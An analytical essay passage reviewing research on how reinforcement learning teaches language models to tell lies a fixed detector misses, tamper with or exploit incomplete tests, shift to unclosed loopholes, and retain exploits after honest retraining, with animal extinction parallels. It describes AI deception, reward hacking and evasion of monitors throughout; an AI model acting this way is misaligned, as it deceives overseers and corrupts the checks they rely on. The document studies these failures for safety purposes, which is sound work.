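The break-even calculation fails for GRPO because the detector's errors are not random. The detector gives the same reply the same score every time, so it either always catches a particular lie or always misses it. A catch rate of 70 per cent means that seven in ten of the lies in the dataset score above the threshold. A model that learns to tell only lies that score below it gets a reward of 2 for every lie.

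GRPO can push a model towards lies that the detector misses. Suppose a group of eight replies contains five honest ones, two lies that the detector would catch and one that it would miss. The reward model scores them as intended, giving each honest reply 1, each caught lie −1 and the uncaught lie 2. Subtracting the group average of 0.625 gives each honest reply an advantage of 0.375, each caught lie −1.625 and the uncaught lie 1.375. The three lies earn an average reward of 0, less than an honest reply, but the uncaught lie still gets the largest push upwards.

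The labels are partly random, because labellers prefer an uncaught lie to the truth only 73 per cent of the time. The reward model averages this out. If it has learned to recognise uncaught lies, it scores each one about 1 point above the truth, so reward that was intermittent in the labels becomes continuous in training.

Cundy and Gleave's data largely support this explanation. The model trained with the 57 per cent detector lied in 93 per cent of its replies, and almost all of its replies scored below the threshold used in labelling. If its lies had resembled those in the dataset, the detector would have caught more than half of them. Under the labelling rule, nearly all of its lies were worth 2, so the average lie was worth far more than 0.29.

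Many of the lies still scored well above honest replies, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though it would also have flagged more honest replies. A fixed detector that caught about 80 per cent of the dataset's lies also caught more replies from models trained with weaker detectors. This is consistent with training having favoured lies that one particular detector missed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide even stronger evidence that a catch rate measured on existing lies may not hold for the lies a model learns to tell. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of existing lies, uncaught lies still made up 34 per cent of replies from a model with one billion weights and 14 per cent from one with 405 billion. If the detector had still caught 99 per cent of the models' lies, uncaught lies could have made up at most 1 per cent of replies. These rates are not directly comparable with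 those in the first study, because the researchers used a variant of GRPO and controlled the distance from the starting model differently.

A mismatch between detector and model could explain part of the gap. Other companies' models wrote the DolusChat replies, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on such text was less accurate on replies written by the model being trained. The detector might therefore miss many of a model's own lies even before training has favoured any of them. Comparing the detector's catch rate on the same model's lies before and after training would help to separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, the model's own lies are rewarded far more reliably than the dataset's catch rate suggests.

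The results with DPO also fit. A model trained with DPO never generates its own lies during training, so it gets no feedback on which lies the detector would miss. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to this lack of exploration. But DPO also uses no separate reward model, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

### Why high catch rates still helped

An uncaught lie earns more reward than the truth, whatever the detector's catch rate. If training always found such lies, GRPO should have produced mostly deceptive models even with the 95 per cent detector, but the model trained with that detector lied in only 8 per cent of its replies. Cundy and Gleave consider two possible reasons: the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the reward model's limited ability to recognise uncaught lies.

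When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, raising the strength of the penalty from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from a peak of 95 per cent of replies to as little as 25 per cent. At strengths below 0.05, about 90 per cent of replies were uncaught lies, and the replies became repetitive. When the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less, and it had no significant effect with DPO.

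If uncaught lies earn 1 more in reward than the truth, and a penalty of strength *c* is the only restraint on them, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an uncaught lie by e^(1/*c*). Suppose 3 per cent of the starting model's replies are uncaught lies and the rest are honest. With a strength of 0.5, the odds increase about sevenfold, and uncaught lies level off at about 19 per cent of replies. With Cundy and Gleave's usual strength of 0.1, the odds increase about 22,000-fold, and nearly every reply becomes an uncaught lie. At that strength, uncaught lies would reach about 96 per cent of replies even if they started at one in a thousand.

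The usual penalty is therefore too weak to explain why models stayed honest at high catch rates, if the reward model scored uncaught lies correctly and training ran long enough to reach the best policy. More likely, the reward model had too few examples of uncaught lies to learn what distinguished them.

Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, trained on the actual rewards instead of the labellers' choices. It could learn more from the same number of examples, and GRPO models trained with it lied more. They became mostly honest only when the catch rate exceeded about 75 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for models trained with the ordinary reward model.

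When the detector caught 88 per cent of all lies, the better-informed reward model correctly scored about 35 per cent of the uncaught lies, and about 25 per cent of replies were deceptive. When the detector caught 70 per cent, those figures rose to about 55 and 90 per cent. Cundy and Gleave doubted that this modest improvement in the reward model could by itself explain an almost fourfold increase in lying.

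However, uncaught lies also become more common as the catch rate falls. They make up 12 per cent of the dataset's lies at the higher catch rate and 30 per cent at the lower one. Multiplying these figures by the share that the reward model scores correctly gives about 4 and 17 per cent of all lies respectively, which is also a fourfold increase. The match is probably a coincidence, since lying need not rise in proportion. But if the model's early lies resemble those in the dataset, it will come across a well-rewarded lie about four times as often, which makes the sharp change less surprising.

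### Random errors and consistent gaps

The break-even calculation would apply to random spot checks. If expensive labellers checked a random 40 per cent of replies, every kind of lie would earn 0.8 on average, less than the truth would, and no kind would reliably go undetected.

A detector is attractive because it needs fewer expensive checks. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 replies, a tenth of them lies, and a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies. Training the detector and reviewing what it flags takes 18,000 expensive checks. If labellers checked the same number of replies at random, the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, so the model would learn to lie. With the detector, the average would be −0.4, assuming that the model doesn't shift towards lies that the detector misses.

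Experiments on reward hacking show the same difference between random and systematic errors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems that it could pass by replacing the tests. They penalised outputs that a monitor flagged as cheating. Some monitors were realistic, while others used the correct labels with a share flipped at random.

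Monitors that made random errors, with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Cheating still took over in most runs with the realistic monitors. Under the random monitor with 90 per cent accuracy, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though only about 35 per cent of honest attempts succeeded. Average reward was a good guide to what the model learned when errors were random.

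In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways. Their monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheat and none of the other two. Penalising flagged outputs eliminated the kind it caught, so the monitor no longer detected any cheating. But another kind rose from 1.6 per cent of outputs before reinforcement learning to about 26 per cent. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

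Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties have this effect, so their experiments don't show how common it is. They also tried leaving the reward unchanged and confining the updates from flagged cheats to a set of added weights, which they removed after training. The resulting model cheated in fewer than 2 per cent of outputs, compared with 4.7 per cent before reinforcement learning.

These results also suggest what might happen if a developer replaced a weak lie detector with a better one, though neither Cundy and Gleave nor Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this. If the new detector caught every lie of the kind the model had learned, those lies would earn −1 and the truth 1, so honesty would be favoured by twice the margin that had favoured lying. In the one-weight policy, such a lie would fall back to half of all answers in half the time it had taken to rise from that level. But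 if the new detector consistently missed some other kind of lie, that kind could spread as the old one disappeared. Someone who measured only the overall rate of deception might then wrongly conclude that the original kind of lie had persisted.

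## Coding models: how a rare cheat takes hold and what remains when it stops paying

Programming exercises are convenient for studying what happens after an evaluator improves, because the evaluator is a set of automatic tests that researchers can replace between training steps. If the tests are incomplete, or the model can tamper with them, a program can pass without solving the exercise. Such a program resembles an undetected lie, because the model is rewarded as if it had solved the exercise.

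### Fewer than 200 cheating examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining several numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it could cheat by changing either one instead of solving the puzzle. The training reward depended on whether the test passed, but the researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, so they knew exactly how often a model cheated.

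Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate a set of example answers. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 example answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2 per cent of the answers they kept, fewer than 200, were cheats.

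Without these examples, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took the models that had stayed honest, fine-tuned them on the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. At first these models cheated in almost none of their outputs, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training and over 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent.

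The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model came to solve about 78 per cent of the puzzles. At least for this model, then, cheating took hold because of the few bad examples.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5, 10 or 20 per cent of them cheats. All three small models they tested were slowest to start cheating when the share was 5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80 per cent of outputs whatever the share, but in the other two models the share also affected the final level. With 5 per cent cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at cheating in about 19 per cent of outputs and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 per cent. With the larger shares, both reached about 45 to 52 per cent.

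Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after training on 2,000 examples with 100 cheats than after training on 15,599 examples with nearly 190. The proportion of cheats seems to matter more than their number. But the larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the puzzles and given it less to gain from cheating.

### A rare act with a reliable reward

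A cheat that appears in only 1 per cent of outputs can still be rewarded every time it works. In *Countdown-Code*, the models rarely tampered with the files at first, but successful tampering always passed the test, so cheating was on a continuous reinforcement schedule. Fine-tuning made the models slightly more likely to try it, and reinforcement learning then rewarded each success.

Suppose each training step samples eight answers to each of 32 puzzles, or 256 answers in all. A model that cheats 1 per cent of the time produces two or three cheats per step. One that cheats once in 10,000 answers produces a cheat about every 39 steps. The second model's first rewarded cheat comes much later, but it receives just as much reward.

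A low success rate is a different obstacle from rarity, because it can make cheating less rewarding than honesty. Suppose each success earns a reward of 1 and honest attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time. A cheat that always works then earns 0.4 more than honesty on average, however rarely the model tries it, while a cheat that works one time in ten earns 0.5 less. Training would tend to spread the first cheat and suppress the second. The experiment therefore shows that a rare behaviour can become dominant when it is reliably rewarded, but it gives no evidence about behaviour that is rewarded only occasionally.

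The same arithmetic may explain why a model's skill at the puzzles matters. A model that solves 95 per cent of them honestly can gain at most 0.05 by cheating. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were slower to start cheating and suggested that these models' earlier training may have emphasised mathematics more. They also found that some models started cheating when their honest performance stopped improving.

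Penalties reduced cheating even when a detected cheat still earned a positive reward. The researchers subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a detected cheat, and each penalty kept the hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20 per cent. With the smallest penalty, a cheat still earned 0.75, but a model that can solve more than three quarters of its puzzles earns more on average by being honest. Cheating was easy to penalise here because software could catch every cheat by checking whether the files had changed. If a detector consistently misses some kinds of cheating, penalties can shift the model towards those kinds.

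### Why the initial rate is a poor forecast

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming problems with one of two deliberate loopholes. They used two sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, and recorded the onset, which they defined as the first step at which at least half of a model's outputs were hacks.

The hack rate before training did not determine when hacking took hold. A model that initially cheated more could take longer to reach that point than one that cheated less. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem.

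Sampling more answers per problem made hacking start earlier. This fits the way a rare behaviour gets its first rewards. If a model cheats in 1 per cent of its answers, a group of 16 answers has a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one cheat, and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues found a better order for the same problems, which let them train a model for almost twice as long before hacking began.

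Chance mattered too, because runs with identical settings reached the onset at different steps. The researchers built a simulator, also called SimHack, that tracks how likely a model is to give a correct answer, a hack or some other output on each problem. At each step it draws answers at random, then adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, in ways learned from real runs.

After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the larger model's median onset of hacking with an error of 11.3 per cent. Predictions based on five real runs of the larger model with the same settings had an error of 23.5 per cent. Five repetitions are therefore too few to establish when hacking typically takes over. A researcher who compared one model trained on a reliable cheat with one trained on an unreliable cheat could easily mistake luck for an effect of the schedule.

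### Switching to honest tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, let a model learn to cheat and then withdrew the reward for cheating. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems. They based its reward on an incomplete set of tests with three exploitable weaknesses, and used a complete set to check whether its programs worked. An output counted as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the incomplete tests but almost none of the complete ones.

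The model's programming improved at first, and its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent around step 100. The pass rate then fell to 12 per cent as cheating spread. The hack rate reached 25 per cent at about step 164 and later levelled off near 65 per cent.

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40 per cent, the researchers made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. In the copy rewarded using the complete tests, the hack rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and to 3 per cent after 80, while working solutions became more common again. Cheating could fall this quickly because the complete tests rewarded honest solutions, whereas withholding all reward would have left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

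The hack rate fell by 34 percentage points in the first 20 steps and by only 3 in the next 60. The one-weight policy slows down similarly. Some of the last 3 per cent may also have been honest mistakes, since a faulty program can pass incomplete tests by luck.

After 80 steps of honest reward, the researchers restored the incomplete tests. The hack rate climbed back to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

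### Knowing the exploit and using it

Beigi and colleagues also measured how well the model understood the exploits, separately from how often it used them. At intervals during training, they showed it the same set of cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the replies. The score was the share of programs for which the model did well on all three questions.

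The score had risen from an honest baseline of about 15 per cent to 74 per cent by the time of the switch. It stayed near 73 per cent under the complete tests, even as the hack rate collapsed. Beigi and colleagues concluded that honest reward had suppressed the exploit without removing what the model had learned about it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but a model can know an exploit without being inclined to use it, just as a security expert can explain how to break into a building without being inclined to do it. Part of this knowledge also stays useful during honest training, because telling correct programs from incorrect ones helps the model write correct ones. A high score therefore doesn't show how likely the model is to cheat under the complete tests.

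The researchers found more direct evidence that this knowledge contributes to cheating. They identified patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied high scores and removed them while the model was working. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding tasks without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. But removing the patterns also reduced partly correct solutions that satisfied the incomplete tests and increased ordinary failures, so the patterns were not specific to cheating.

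Beigi and colleagues gave every output from another copy of the model a random reward between 0 and 1. The score fell back towards 15 per cent within 70 steps, and only 4 to 7 per cent of outputs still looked like hacks. The one-weight policy doesn't predict this, since random reward gives cheating and honesty the same average reward. Many random updates to shared weights may have damaged the model's abilities more generally, in which case the falling score would not mean that it had lost the exploits specifically.

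### Was the second climb faster?

Relearning took 22 steps and the original learning took 164, about seven and a half times as many. Some of that difference may come from the starting points, because relearning began at a hack rate of 3 per cent and the original learning probably began much lower.

In the one-weight policy, the time a reliable cheat takes to become common is roughly inversely proportional to how often the model tries it at the start. A model that starts at 0.4 per cent would take about seven and a half times as long to reach 25 per cent as one that starts at 3 per cent, even if neither had ever cheated before. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, in large groups, the slower model would have to start at about 0.1 per cent to produce the same ratio. A starting rate of 0.4 or 0.1 per cent would not be surprising in a model new to these exploits, so the faster return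 does not by itself require any memory of the earlier training.

For a closer comparison, the researchers examined 200 versions of the model saved before cheating took hold. Among those with a hack rate below 5 per cent, the versions that scored highest on the questions about exploits averaged 37 per cent after 20 more steps. A model learning to cheat for the first time could therefore increase its hack rate as fast from that point as the retrained model did. The honest phase seems to have returned the retrained model to a late stage of its original learning rather than to the beginning.

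Among the same versions, those that scored lowest had an average hack rate of only 5 per cent 20 steps later. This suggests that a network's future hack rate depends on more than its current one, whereas in the one-weight policy the current rate completely determines the future. The evidence is limited because the high scorers may have started nearer the top of the 0 to 5 per cent range, and a model that cheats in 4 per cent of its outputs is much closer to frequent cheating than one that cheats in 0.1 per cent.

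Models sometimes relearn a cheat without any change in how reward is given. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported in March 2026 that in some long runs the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly. This was not extinction, because the hacks could earn reward throughout. The researchers could not explain the collapse.

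### Closing one loophole at a time

A developer who discovers a cheat may fix the weakness it exploits and leave others open. Beigi and colleagues tested this by closing two of the three weaknesses for some copies of their model. Within 60 steps, hacks that used the remaining weakness made up 49 to 61 per cent of outputs, depending on which one they had left open. At the time of the switch, all hacks together had made up 40 per cent.

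Closing a loophole removed the reward for one form of cheating, but the model could still earn more reward by cheating in another way than by solving the harder problems honestly. Its understanding of the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more. Someone who monitored only the closed loopholes would have seen the cheating extinguished.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift over many repairs to simulated regulations. They trained a model to propose strategies in 72 invented or reconstructed settings, such as financial rules with a known gap. The model received the rules and the scoring criteria but no instruction to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited a gap, the researchers added a rule to close it, and later strategies that broke the new rule earned no reward.

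As the rules were repaired, training kept moving towards subtler loopholes that were harder to detect, and the rules did not stabilise. In 32 settings based on real regulations that governments had later amended, the model's strategies covered about 61 per cent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed.

The design encouraged this search, though. A valid strategy earned a bonus if it beat the best score so far, so the reward favoured finding new advantages as well as using existing ones. The prompt also showed the model every repair. The experiment shows that extinguishing particular exploits doesn't necessarily reduce exploitation overall, but a model would probably search less hard under an ordinary reward.

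### Relapse after extinction in animals

Extinguished behaviour often returns in animals as well. In their review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2020), Bouton, Maren and McNally concluded that extinction depends mainly on new learning that inhibits the response, and erases little of the original learning. This inhibition operates mainly in the place where the animal learned it.

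The closest animal parallel to the restored tests is rapid reacquisition. *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice Is Dependent upon the Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex, Cerebellum, and Amygdala* describes nine mice that had learned to blink at a signal. Within three sessions of extinction, they blinked on fewer than 5 per cent of trials. When training resumed, all nine blinked on more than half the trials within one to three sessions, faster than the first time. Like the coding model, the mice had kept something from their earlier training even though the behaviour had almost disappeared.

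Spontaneous recovery requires time but no new reward. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk, who conditioned rats to fear a signal, extinguished the fear and tested separate groups after delays of up to 14 days in their home cages. Rats tested after longer delays showed more fear.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then extinguished the pressing in a second chamber with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. Back in the first chamber, the rats pressed more than ten times as often as in the second, although pressing still brought no food.

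A change of surroundings revived lever pressing even without a return to the place of training. Bouton and colleagues trained other rats to press a lever and extinguished the behaviour in the same chamber, then tested them in one where they had received food but never pressed a lever. The rats pressed 67 per cent more there than in the extinction chamber. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some rats twelve sessions of extinction instead of four. These rats pressed less overall, but the change of chamber increased their pressing just as reliably.

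A network can show something like renewal, though not spontaneous recovery, because its output depends on its input. Retraining it on one kind of prompt may barely change its behaviour on another kind, and more retraining on the first kind may not help.

### Retraining in a different setting

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to misbehave on tasks unrelated to coding tests. Safety training with chat-style prompts made the models behave well in chat-style tests, but they still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions instead of just answering a question. Chat-style tests alone would have suggested that the safety training had worked.

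Golechha and colleagues repeated the first part of this work with openly available models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but only some then misbehaved in other settings, and only on some tests. The wider misbehaviour may therefore depend on details of the model or its training that differed between the two studies.

Rewarding a model according to the form of a request can divide its behaviour just as sharply. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests when they were put in plain words. In 60 steps, the share of rewritten test requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 8 to 82 per cent, while the share for plain requests barely changed. Each step included both forms, so the model learned to comply with one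 while being penalised for complying with the other.

The researchers also trained some models beforehand to follow a written set of principles, including one against causing harm. Those models answered 60 per cent of the rewritten requests harmfully after 60 steps, but by step 120 their rate was almost as high as the original model's. Rewarding them for following the principles on other prompts slowed the increase further but did not prevent it, and the rate reached 65 per cent at step 120.

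Training does sometimes carry over from one setting to another. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary programming problems after it had learned to cheat on the arithmetic puzzles. Another language model judged that 38 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, up from 3 per cent before any training. The model now cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its programs instead of altering the tests. Penalising cheating on the puzzles reduced the rate on the programming problems to as little as 15 per cent, so the correction also carried over, but only partly.

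In an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to have hidden misbehaviour that appeared in response to a trigger, then gave them safety training. According to Beigi and colleagues, the safety training refined the models' recognition of when to misbehave but did not remove the underlying capability. The experiment showed that a trained disposition could survive safety training, but not that ordinary training would create one.

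None of these experiments on language models varied how often the behaviour earned reward before extinction began. Beigi and colleagues made all their copies from one version of the model, which had been rewarded every time an exploit worked. Their results therefore describe how a continuously rewarded cheat declines and returns, and don't test for a partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

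A reward rate that makes a behaviour slower to fade may not make it more likely to return. In *Greater reinforcement rate during training increases spontaneous recovery*, Thrailkill, Kimball and colleagues (2018) used multiple schedules with pigeons and a child, and found that behaviour rewarded more often in training recovered more after extinction. A rarely rewarded cheat could therefore take longer to fade than a reliably rewarded one and still be less likely to return.
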